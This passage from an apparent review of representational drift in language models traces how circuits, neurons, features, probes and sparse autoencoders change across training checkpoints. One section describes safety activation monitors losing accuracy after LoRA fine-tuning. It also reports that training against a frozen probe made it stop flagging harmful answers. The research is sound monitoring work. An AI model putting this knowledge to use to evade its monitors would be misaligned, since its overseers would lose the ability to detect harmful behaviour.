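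Yao and colleagues then built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for the fully trained Pythia-1B. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural subjects, the head (L13 H7) carries this information to the end of the sentence, and eight neurons in the last two layers raise or lower the probability of the correct verb form. The circuit's necessity is 78% and its sufficiency 83%. Including all the neurons in those layers, about 6,000 times as many, raises the scores only to 83% and 88%. A single direction in the activity of L13 H7 accounts for essentially all of the head's effect.

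The circuit also worked on other sentence types, scoring 73% for necessity and 82% for sufficiency on examples from Wikipedia, but it failed when an adverb came just before the verb. Yao and colleagues built it partly by hand and don't claim it is complete. L15 H2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry number, and the circuit leaves out the first layer's MLP because ablating that MLP damages the model's predictions in general.

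This is a good, compact example of a weights-based account, but nobody could have given it at step 2,000, when the model already made verbs agree slightly more reliably. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit serves as a scaffold for the later one. They compare the change to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces that solution with a more general one, but they leave the cause open.

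### Nodes that settle before their connections

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, also found that connections changed after the components had largely settled. They studied how models predict a noun that fits the role set up by a preposition. For example, a place such as "office" should follow "The courier delivered the package to the", and an instrument such as "truck" should follow "The courier delivered the package with the". They traced circuits for eight such roles, scoring connections with the same method as Tigges and colleagues.

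In Pythia-1B, the 20 most important heads and MLPs for each role settled between step 128 and step 50,000. After that, connection density and the distribution of importance among the nodes kept changing. For some roles, the share of the model's performance that the circuit could reproduce alone also rose and fell sharply. For nouns that name a beneficiary, this share peaked at step 50,000 and then dropped.

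"Settled" is a loose description here, because Aljaafari and colleagues required a minimum overlap of only 0.6 between the sets at neighbouring checkpoints. They measured overlap as the number of shared nodes divided by the number of nodes in either set. Two sets of 20 that share 15 nodes meet this threshold, since 15/25 = 0.6, so a quarter of the nodes could still change from one checkpoint to the next. The circuit for expressions of time had settled by step 5,000 on this measure, yet their map of its strongest connections contained no attention heads at step 71,000 and seven at the end of pretraining.

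The earliest dates are also doubtful. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from checkpoints where the model performs badly are generally not meaningful, and a model at step 128 can do very little. Their study found an overlap of 24 to 51% for nodes but only 11 to 17% for connections, but these figures compare different models and don't measure change during training. The agreement study, in which Yao and colleagues tested the routes directly, therefore gives stronger evidence on whether connections outlast their nodes.

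### An earlier circuit that the finished model hides

In the cases so far, the model performed the task about as well before the change as after it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, describe a circuit that changed while performance went from bad to good. They returned to indirect-object identification and found that Pythia models go through an early stage in which they do worse than guessing between the two names. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose the correct name on only 32% of prompts because it tended to repeat the name that had already occurred twice. Nine other training runs of the same model went through a similar stage.

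Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that copied the repeated name to the output. When they replaced these heads' activity with an average, the preference for the correct name improved in all four models they tested. They then examined L8 H9, the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained Pythia-160M. At step 2,000, less than 1% of its attention from the end of the sentence went to the second mention of that name. This rose to 85% at step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training.

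They also copied the finished head's weights into the same head at step 2,000 and left the rest of the early model unchanged. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. The difference between the two names' scores rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value of 3.79. In the 410M and 1B models, the same procedure moved the difference 68% and 41% of the way. The weights of this one head therefore account for a substantial part of the improvement, and they work even when the rest of the model is from much earlier in training.

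The same ablation can also have opposite effects at different checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin used random numbers to replace the model's activity at the second mention of the repeated name. This raised the score difference by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. An experimenter who studied only the finished model would conclude that this activity helps, without learning that it was harmful earlier in training.

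The behaviour changed along with the circuit, so this isn't drift. Pythia-160M's general prediction error fell steadily through the same period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so that measure would not have shown that the model got worse at this task and then recovered.

### Drift or late learning

The change in Pythia-1B's agreement circuit nearly counts as drift under the definition used here. The test sentences stayed the same, performance was roughly stable, and the change accumulated without reversing. The model was still learning other things, but the definition allows for that.

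However, the mice in the parietal recordings had finished learning before the recordings began, and the language models had not. L13 H7 took over mainly between steps 5,000 and 50,000. Pythia-160M's general prediction error was still falling quickly at the start of that period, and there is little reason to think the larger model had stopped improving. A score of 99% on simple sentences also leaves almost no room for improvement, so the new circuit might handle other sentences better, or free some of the network for other uses, without raising this score.

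The shrinking group of neurons looks more like late learning. It shrank in nearly all runs, which random movement along a solution manifold would not explain. Most of the change came early, and of the 31 neurons in Pythia-1B's final group, 29 were already in it at step 50,000. Among models of drift, the closest match is the slow phase that Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak described, in which noisy training pushes a network towards sparser solutions after its error has settled. But nobody has shown that noise made the agreement circuits sparser.

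The changes of leading head are harder to classify. In the six Pythia-410M runs where the leading head changed, the new one was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. This pattern could be due to chance, or each run could have been improving on whatever circuit it happened to start with. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that the neurons carrying a behaviour can also keep changing after the behaviour settles.

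Training a finished model further on the same mixture of text, until its general performance stops improving, would help to separate drift from late learning. Late learning should eventually end, so if the leading heads still changed, that would be good evidence for drift. Changing the mixture would make the result hard to interpret. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuit for indirect-object identification in another model, OLMo-2-1B, scored 50 to 70% for necessity through most of pretraining, but only 9 to 13% after a final stage with curated data and a falling learning rate. However, the model's accuracy on the task had also changed considerably.

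## Neurons and learned features followed through pretraining

In the agreement circuit, the leading attention heads changed more than the few most important neurons. To find out whether a language model's neurons generally keep their roles, researchers need to follow many behaviours at once and know how much of each measured change is noise. Piotr Wilam's preprint, *Representational drift in a code model*, comes closest to doing this. He followed 169 pieces of Python grammar through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens. The learning rate was constant throughout.

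### Choosing the neurons

Wilam uses "construct" to mean a piece of grammar, such as the keyword "for", the built-in function "len" or the list comprehension. For each construct, he generated 720 prompts in which the token has its grammatical role and 720 in which the same token appears without that role, for instance inside a comment. He then compared the activity of all 147,456 MLP neurons at that token between the two sets.

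He measured each neuron's activity in units of its usual variation on ordinary code, so that neurons could be compared. If a neuron averages 2.5 units above its usual level on "for" loops and 0.5 units above it on the word "for" in comments, its score for the construct is 2. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores (7,373 neurons) are the construct's carriers. The term "carriers" is a little strong, because a high score shows only that a neuron responds to the construct, not that the model uses the neuron.

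Wilam drew the prompts twice, using the same eight templates for each construct but different surrounding code. At each trained checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two draws shared about 84% of their neurons, compared with 5% for random sets of that size. Changing the surrounding code alone can therefore produce about 16% turnover, which he subtracted from the turnover between checkpoints. This baseline serves the same purpose as comparing two halves of one session in the mouse recordings, but it doesn't account for the choice of templates.

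### Behaviour, reliance and membership

For 16 of the constructs, the grammar decides or narrows down the next token. For example, Python requires a colon after "for x in y". Wilam measured the model's loss at these positions, defined as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token and measured in nats. Of his 24 loss curves, 15 fell between the first checkpoint and 84 billion tokens, about 4% of the way through training. After that, none fell, 20 stayed flat and four rose. Under his strictest threshold for a change, 14 rose, so the model's behaviour had stopped improving but was only roughly constant.

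Meanwhile, the model relied increasingly on the neurons that were carriers at the time. Wilam removed each construct's carriers and compared the rise in loss with the rise from removing random sets of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of pretraining. An extra 0.40 nats cuts the probability of the correct token by about a third.

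The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.03 to 0.66 at 84 billion tokens and from 0.10 to 0.70 at the end, so the growth over training as a whole is more certain than the growth after behaviour had settled. Results also differed greatly between constructs. Removing the carriers of "try" raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing random neurons did, but for half of the 16 constructs, at least one of 320 random sets, when removed, raised the loss by as much as the carriers did.

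The carrier sets kept changing throughout pretraining. The table gives the median turnover across all 169 constructs, after subtracting the 16% that the choice of prompts can explain. It compares checkpoints at fixed distances, because turnover grows with distance and the later checkpoints are further apart.

| Distance between checkpoints | Early reading | Late reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 54% (from 4.19 billion tokens) | 19% (just before 84 billion) |
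| 20,000–30,000 steps | 40% (from 84 billion tokens) | 30% (near the end) |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | 53% (from 84 billion tokens) | 35% (near the end) |

The change slowed at every distance but remained well above the noise. Sets cut at the top 1% or 2% changed at nearly the same rate, relative to the most they could have changed, so the 5% cut-off isn't responsible for this result.

Only 14% of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training. Removing the old carriers from the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons (interval −0.01 to 0.42). Wilam concludes that the old carriers can't be told apart from random neurons and that the current carriers have taken over their function. The second conclusion is better supported, because removing the old carriers raised the loss by 0.28 nats less than removing the current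 ones (interval 0.11 to 0.77). The 0.14-nat difference between the old carriers and random neurons could still be a real effect.

Linear probes could read the constructs from the model's activations with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at the three trained checkpoints where Wilam used them. He compares this to the stable task information in mouse parietal cortex. The probe result shows that the information stayed readable, but not that one fixed set of readout weights would have kept working.

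### Neurons that leave and return

Wilam counted about 18 million cases in which a neuron left a construct's carrier set between neighbouring checkpoints. In 57% of them, the neuron later returned to the same set. Among comparable neurons that were outside the set at the same moment, only 17% later entered it. In 92.5% of the departures, the neuron's score fell by more than it differed between the two draws of prompts, so few departures were marginal.

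However, no earlier set came back as a whole. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at each checkpoint was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint, as expected if change accumulates. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct, and a changing sample from that pool.

The pool can't be both small and fixed. If every set were a random sample of 7,373 neurons from a fixed pool, an overlap of 14% between distant sets would imply a pool of about 53,000 neurons, more than a third of the model's neurons. It seems more likely that the pool also changes, but more slowly than the sets do. The median absence was 10,000 steps, so many neurons returned fairly soon.

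### Whether the analysis could have missed settling

Wilam had expected most carrier sets to settle, and he registered nine predictions on that assumption before he analysed the checkpoints. His original rule for detecting settling gave dates for 12 or 13 constructs, depending on the version, but each version put them all at a single checkpoint near the end. The sets seemed more stable there only because the remaining checkpoints were closer together. He then made the rule stricter, and no construct met it.

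He changed the rule after seeing the data, which is a reason to distrust the new rule, but he also tested whether it could detect settling. He altered the measured curves so that they settled at known points in training. The rule detected over 99% of abrupt settlings at every point from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and over 99% of gradual ones up to 500 billion. It gave no false alarms in 338 unaltered curves. But it missed every gradual settling at 1 trillion tokens or later, so the carriers could have been settling slowly during much of training, which is compatible with the steady fall in turnover.

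Wilam also looked at a branch of the training run in which the learning rate fell between 1.57 and 1.67 trillion tokens. Carrier sets changed more slowly there for all 169 constructs. The mixture of training data changed at the same moment, so the slowdown could be due to either change or both.

### Five possible causes

Wilam discusses five possible causes. He wrote this account after seeing the results, so the causes are hypotheses for other experiments to test.

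- Free diffusion means that noise in the updates moves the weights at random in directions that don't affect the loss, as in the network that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analysed. This could explain why the weights keep moving, but at a constant learning rate the speed should also be constant. Instead it fell. In the one layer Wilam measured, the weights moved 65% as far as a free random walk over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training, and only 30% as far late in training.
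- Displacement means that new learning takes over neurons and pushes existing carriers out. The support is weak. Carrier sets turned over slightly more when other constructs' sets were growing more, with a rank correlation of only 0.09. Neurons that belonged to many sets turned over least, although competition should affect them most.
- Branching means that a neuron starts responding to related constructs as its response to the original one weakens. Wilam found signs of this at first, but they disappeared when he excluded pairs of constructs whose prompts happened to contain the same tokens.
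- Equivalent implementations means that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves the model among them. Wilam considers this the best supported, because the information stays readable, departed neurons often return, and the movement of the weights seems confined.
- Weight decay could move weights even when the loss gives no reason to change them. Wilam neither credits nor excludes it, because OpenCoder's release doesn't state the optimiser settings. The weights in the measured layer grew by more than 80% overall, so decay was not the dominant influence on their size.

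The evidence against free diffusion includes a failed prediction. According to Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's calculation, representations of frequent inputs should drift more slowly, so common constructs should keep more of their carriers. Wilam found no such relation. At 19 closely spaced checkpoints, the median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of carriers it kept was −0.07. A pilot with 30 constructs had given +0.54, but that result did not replicate with 162.

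OpenCoder's training data isn't public, so Wilam estimated the frequencies from 253,398 other Python files. Errors in these estimates would weaken any real correlation. But the same estimates weakly predicted when the model's response to a construct would stop shrinking, so they contain some information. The result is reasonable evidence that the prediction doesn't carry over from a two-layer linear network to a language model in which many constructs share neurons.

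The idea of equivalent implementations is close to that of a solution manifold, but it can apply to only part of what OpenCoder does. The model's loss on the training text as a whole kept falling, so it wasn't only moving among equally good solutions. Wilam suggests that diffusion and equivalent implementations may describe one process, in which noise moves the weights within a region of equally good solutions. He doesn't know why that region would get smaller.

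He proposes separating the causes by training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and saving checkpoints from before the carriers form. If noise drives the turnover, the turnover should slow as the learning rate falls. The learning rate also affects how fast the model learns, so it would help to compare the two runs at the same loss.

All of these results come from a single-author preprint about one training run. The prompts are synthetic, and the scoring method comes from Wilam's own companion paper. Behaviour and reliance are known for only 16 constructs. The carriers changed for the other 153, but calling this drift assumes that performance on those constructs was stable too.

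### Facts in a larger model

The nearest independent comparison is with neurons that help a model recall facts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, used 906 simple prompts, such as "The capital of France is the city of", and scored each MLP neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer *w*:

*I*(*v*) = log *p*(*w* | *x* + *v*) − log *p*(*w* | *x*).

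Here *v* is what the neuron adds to *x*, the token's list of numbers. At each checkpoint, they selected the 1% of neurons with the largest scores, positive or negative. They applied this method to OLMo-7B, a dense model, in which every token passes through all the neurons.

Wang and colleagues measured the overlap *J* between the sets at neighbouring checkpoints by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number in at least one of the sets. *J* is lower than the share of neurons kept, which is 2*J*/(1 + *J*) when the sets are the same size. The overlap peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000, which means about 19% of the neurons stayed in the set. By step 600,000, it was 4.9%, or about 9% kept. OpenCoder kept 49% of its carriers over about 91,000 steps, its longest interval between neighbouring checkpoints.

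These neurons matter to the model, since ablating the top 1% in OLMo-7B reduced the share of prompts with the correct answer among its ten most likely tokens by 96% on average. But the turnover figures are harder to interpret than Wilam's. Wang and colleagues give no baseline for how much the top 1% would change with different prompts at a single checkpoint. Their later checkpoints were also further apart than the early ones, which could explain some of the decline. They didn't limit the comparison to facts on which performance was stable either, so some of the turnover may reflect learning.

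The same measure showed stability in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 small networks, called experts, and sends each token through eight of them. OLMoE's overlap reached 44.2% by the end of training, so about 61% of the neurons stayed in the set. The method therefore doesn't always produce values as low as those for OLMo-7B. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but they acknowledge that OLMoE also trained for twice as many steps on a different mixture of text.

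Even OLMoE looks much less stable over a longer interval. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks the neurons inside each expert by importance. The rankings at neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.94, but the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34. Small changes can add up to a drop this large, since a correlation of 0.94 per step falls to about 0.35 after 17 steps if the steps are independent.

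### Neurons that several models share

Neurons that respond to the same things in separately trained models provide evidence of persistence. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed and found that 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation.

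Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through training by comparing five copies of GPT-2 Small at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000. They matched each neuron in one copy to the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 5 million tokens. They then subtracted from this correlation the best one available after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. About 5% of neurons qualified. More than 80% of those still qualified at a later checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% did.

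A neuron counts as persistent here if it still has a close match in the other model, whether or not it still responds to what it responded to before. It could in principle change its tuning, match a different neuron, and still count. That probably doesn't happen often enough to explain a rate above 80%, but Nandan and colleagues didn't test this directly by correlating each neuron's activity with its own activity at earlier checkpoints.

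The finding also provides little information about the other 95% of neurons. Nandan and colleagues report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. If this result holds up, it would be remarkable, because it would mean GPT-2 Small hardly needs most of its MLP neurons.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

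Other groups followed features instead of neurons. Sparse autoencoders make this difficult, because each one learns its own dictionary and the features at one checkpoint don't come matched to those at another. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It takes the activity *x*_c that the same token produces at each checkpoint *c* and computes a single list of feature activations,

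*f* = ReLU(Σ_c *E*_c *x*_c + *b*).

It then reconstructs the activity at each checkpoint separately, as *D*_c *f* + *b*_c. The matrices *E*_c and *D*_c belong to one checkpoint, but *f* is common to all of them. Training minimises

Σ_c ‖*x*_c − *D*_c *f* − *b*_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i *f*_i ‖*D*_c,i‖,

where *D*_c,i is the direction that represents feature *i* at checkpoint *c*. The second term penalises long directions, so if a feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activity at a checkpoint, its direction there shrinks towards zero. The length of the direction therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present. If it is 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 1.9 at a late one, the feature belongs almost entirely to the late one.

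In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study subject-verb agreement. They examined one of their models, Pythia-1B, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The 4-billion-token checkpoint is close to step 2,000, by which point Yao and colleagues found that the same model could already make verbs agree. The comparison between 4 and 286 billion tokens therefore covers the period in which the leading heads changed.

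Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would hurt agreement at each of three checkpoints, then divided each effect by the sum of the three. A feature that responds to the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most at the first checkpoint. One that responds to prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. The most important features mostly mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but many others mattered almost only at one of the two. So features also changed after accuracy levelled off, though much of the important structure stayed.

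The features also became more abstract. Early ones often responded to particular tokens, and later ones to grammatical categories. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes a similar shift from tokens to concepts in an English-Japanese model. Wilam found a related trend in neurons. OpenCoder has separate tokens for indented and unindented "for", and the overlap between their carrier sets rose from 44% of the maximum possible given the noise at the first checkpoint to 59% at the last. Such a consistent direction of change looks more like continued learning than random drift.

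Bayazit and colleagues caution that their results depend on which checkpoints they chose and on subjective labels for the features. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the dependence on checkpoint choice by using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features that weren't already present at the start formed around step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, most of them then remained present at more than 60% of the checkpoints.

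That figure understates how persistent the features were, because Pythia's early checkpoints are close together and 11 of the 32 come from before step 1,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 21 of 32 checkpoints, or 66%. A typical feature therefore lasted through nearly all of the remaining training.

The directions of these features changed more. Around step 1,000, most of them became nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then kept rotating gradually, but at the end they still resembled their directions from just after step 1,000.

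A crosscoder may make features look more persistent than they are, because it gives each feature one activation for all checkpoints. If what a feature responds to shifted slightly over training, the crosscoder would have to average over the change or split the feature in two. Ge and colleagues argue that the crosscoder doesn't often merge unrelated features, since merged features would be hard to interpret and theirs weren't. They also found that it reconstructed activity about as well as separate sparse autoencoders. These are good reasons to trust the crosscoder's overall results, but they don't rule out small changes in what a feature responds to.

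Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, avoided this by training separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints and matching features afterwards. They counted two features at neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activity correlated at 0.5 or more across 20,000 tokens. With this method, they found far less persistence. In Pythia-160M, only 51 features were stable across at least four of the six checkpoints after the start, although 2,408 were active at the end.

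The features that responded to the widest range of tokens lasted longest. Of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000, 43% survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Some of this loss is probably noise, since two autoencoders trained separately can find different features even in the same activity. A baseline like Wilam's would help estimate how much.

What the 51 persistent features responded to was largely settled by step 1,000, but their directions were not. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the final directions with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). Nearly all of the effect of removal came from 19 features that mostly respond to things like broken characters and text fragments. Removing the other 32, which were easier to interpret, had almost no measurable effect, so the persistent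 features are not a stable core of concepts.

### How far the results conflict

| Study | What it followed | Interval | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam | Top 5% of neurons for each construct | About 91,000 steps | 49% of the set |
| Wang and colleagues | Top 1% of neurons for facts, in OLMo-7B | Neighbouring checkpoints, up to 100,000 steps | 9–19% of the set |
| Nandan and colleagues | Neurons with a match in another model | 100,000 steps or more | Over 80% still had a match |
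| Bayazit and colleagues | Crosscoder features for agreement | 4 to 286 billion tokens | Most of the important ones |
| Ge and colleagues | Crosscoder features in general | Most of training | Most features that formed early |
| Stecher and colleagues | Separately learned features, matched by activity | At least four of six checkpoints | 51 features |

The neuron and crosscoder results are compatible, because a feature can outlast the neurons that produce it. The crosscoders were trained on a layer's output, a list of numbers to which many neurons contribute. If spare neurons gradually take over from the original ones, as redundant units can, a feature may end up being produced by entirely different neurons while the layer's output along the feature's direction stays the same. A crosscoder would then find one unchanged feature.

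Wilam points out that Nandan and colleagues used widely spaced checkpoints, but this can explain at most part of why universal neurons appeared to persist. Wide spacing normally makes turnover look larger, as it did in OLMoE. It can hide neurons that leave and return between checkpoints, but not neurons that leave for good. Universal neurons probably persist because they are an unusual group, selected for doing something that several models learn independently.

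The size of the set may matter too. Even among neurons selected for one behaviour, the few dozen in the agreement circuit mostly persisted, while carrier sets of 7,373 did not. A large set includes many neurons that contribute little, and the model can presumably replace those with little effect on its performance. But size can't fully explain the difference, because Wilam's sets changed at nearly the same rate when he kept only the top 1%. Selecting neurons by their effect on the output doesn't guarantee persistence either, since Wang and colleagues did that and found the highest turnover of all.

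Nobody has yet followed neurons and features through the same checkpoints of the same model, with a noise baseline for both. OpenCoder would be a good candidate, since Wilam has already measured its carriers. If a crosscoder trained on its checkpoints found lasting features for constructs whose carriers had almost all changed, the result would directly show that features can persist while the neurons behind them are replaced.

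## Probes and feature dictionaries reused after further training

A language model with fixed weights doesn't drift in the sense used here, so a probe or sparse autoencoder that worked on it at release still works a year later. Problems arise when researchers fit a tool to one checkpoint and use it on a later one, or on a version fine-tuned for a particular purpose with further training on a smaller set of examples.

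Fine-tuning usually changes what a model does, so the resulting change in its representations often isn't drift under the strict definition. But it affects tools that depend on the old activations in the same way drift does.

### Safety probes after an update

Some developers use probes as monitors, which check a model's activations for signs of trouble during use. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained such probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Duan then applied the probes unchanged to the models after 12 kinds of update.

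Some of the updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. The others used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add a correction to them, or QLoRA, which does the same on top of a quantized model. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A "big drop" is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and a probe is "unusable" if its AUC is below 0.70.

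| Update | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

These percentages come from 2,520 measurements, many of them closely related. Duan tested every probe at six layers and with five samples of training data, but the fine-tuning results come from only four main training runs per model. The contrast with quantization is large enough to trust, but the exact percentages could differ considerably in another set of runs. The table also doesn't show that QLoRA is worse than LoRA for probes, because the QLoRA runs used only safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data.

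Across all the updates, 57% of the probe measurements for personal information showed a big drop, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests. Probes for unsafe requests were the most stable even though some of the fine-tuning trained refusals directly, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily ruin the probe for it.

One reason may be that these probes had more room for error, with a median AUC of 0.993 before any update, compared with 0.848 for personal information. The day-1 decoder in the four-neuron example similarly lost a quarter of its margin by day 15 but little accuracy. Duan suggests instead that narrow distinctions, such as whether a text contains an actual phone number, lie along directions that fine-tuning easily shifts.

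Probes for unsafe requests aren't always so stable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test with the same prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, AUC fell by 8.1 points out of 100 after one form of LoRA training on just 256 examples. Quantization again had almost no effect on that model.

A probe can also fail while its AUC stays high, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning lowered a frozen probe's scores for both harmful and harmless answers. The probe eventually stopped flagging the harmful ones, even though the two classes remained separable.

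### A larger loss in small models

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a much larger loss, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three models tested. These appear to be the small models used for most of the paper's controlled experiments. They have eight layers and represent each token with 256 numbers, and Dingeto trained them from scratch on 120,000 stories made by filling in a template with names, places and objects.

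This was a lot of training for such a model. At 128 stories per step, the batch size Dingeto gives for related runs, 1,500 steps would cover 192,000 stories, more than the whole training set. Dingeto writes that Duan reports the same drift in larger models. It may well be the same kind of change, but it was smaller in Duan's models, where the typical probe lost only a few hundredths of AUC after LoRA training.

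Dingeto could restore the old probes without any labelled examples. Let *h*ᵢ be the old model's activity for text *i*, and *h*′ᵢ the new model's activity for the same text. The method looks for a matrix *A* and a list of offsets *b* that minimise

Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − *Ah*′ᵢ − *b*‖².

The old probe then receives *Ah*′ + *b* in place of *h*′. For the four neurons on day 30, a suitable matrix *A* would put neuron B's activity in neuron A's place and neuron D's in neuron C's. A left run would again look like (4, 0, −4, 0), measured from the mean, and the day-1 rule would again give 8. If the old probe's weights are *w*, applying this map is equivalent to using new weights *A*ᵀ*w* and adjusting the threshold. The readout therefore does change, but the change comes from comparing two checkpoints instead of from labels.

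With about 7,000 pairs of activations, this procedure restored the probes in all nine cases Dingeto tried. Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change had occurred. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can correct activity along only one or four directions, recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. A pure rotation recovered about half of it, and non-orthogonal changes of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it.

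The "half" is tentative, because only one of the three cases behind it compares an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model, and the other two compare models trained from different random seeds. The figure is still good evidence that the change was more than the rotation Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derived for a linear network.

### Information that moved and information that is gone

When an old probe fails, the information may still be in the activations in another form, or it may have disappeared. Training a fresh probe on the new activations with labelled examples can help distinguish these cases. If the fresh probe does as well as the old one originally did, the information is still present but encoded differently. If it fails too, the information is no longer in a form that this kind of probe can use.

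In Duan's models, most of the signal that old probes lost had moved. Fresh probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases Duan checked. Results from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, were more mixed. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), training with a reward for coding lowered an old probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. A fresh probe scored 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

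The paper warns against concluding that half of the information moved and half vanished. A linear probe can do worse because the information has become harder to extract with a weighted sum, even if a more complex probe could still recover it. The fresh probe also needs enough examples, separate test data and comparable training, or its own errors will look like lost information.

Dingeto gives a clearer example of loss. He trained Pythia-160M with additional linear predictors that encouraged it to keep certain words readable from its activations. A newly trained probe could then identify with 99% accuracy which of 64 words stood eight tokens earlier. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without the predictors, a new probe reached only 32%. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 17%, close to the 14% for a model never trained with the predictors, so realigning the old probe could not have made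 up for the loss.

### Sparse autoencoders after fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder has a harder task than a probe because it has to reconstruct all of a layer's activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained one on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and then fine-tuned CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs. The fraction of variance in CLIP's activity that the original autoencoder failed to explain rose from 0.22 before fine-tuning to 1.28 afterwards. A value above 1 means that the reconstruction was less accurate than using the average activity for every input.

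A value above 1 means that the dictionary did worse than reconstructing every activation as zero. This can happen when its reconstructions point in the wrong direction or are much too large. For example, if the true value is 1, reconstructing it as 2.2 gives a squared error of 1.44, while reconstructing it as zero gives an error of 1. Only 19% of the original features remained in use. The CKA score between the old and new activity was 0.40. A rotation alone would have left CKA at 1, so rotating the old dictionary could not have fully restored its accuracy.

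Small changes in a model's activations can cause large changes in the feature activations that a dictionary computes from them. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained all the weights of three copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, one each on 2,000 examples of logical inference, arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. Chopra then compared activations before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.96. But for logical inference, the similarity of the feature activations in the largest dictionary fell to 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22.

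Thresholds probably explain part of this difference. In these dictionaries, a feature is zero until its input passes a threshold, and then equals the input. If the threshold is 1 and the input falls from 1.1 to 0.9, the feature falls from 1.1 to 0. To know how much of the fall is due to fine-tuning in particular, one would also have to measure how far random noise of the same size moves the features. A change in the features also doesn't prove that the dictionary is out of date, because the change may correctly reflect something the model has learned.

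Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested how changes accumulate over several rounds of training. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on text written by the previous generation. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of real text. The models trained on generated text became worse at predicting real text, so this is another case of changed performance rather than strict drift.

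In Gemma, the old dictionary's disadvantage relative to the control was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. In Pythia, it grew with each generation for every dictionary size and design. The control was also still training, so these differences don't measure all of the damage. At layer 5, self-generated text did little additional harm, but further training itself may still have made the dictionary worse.

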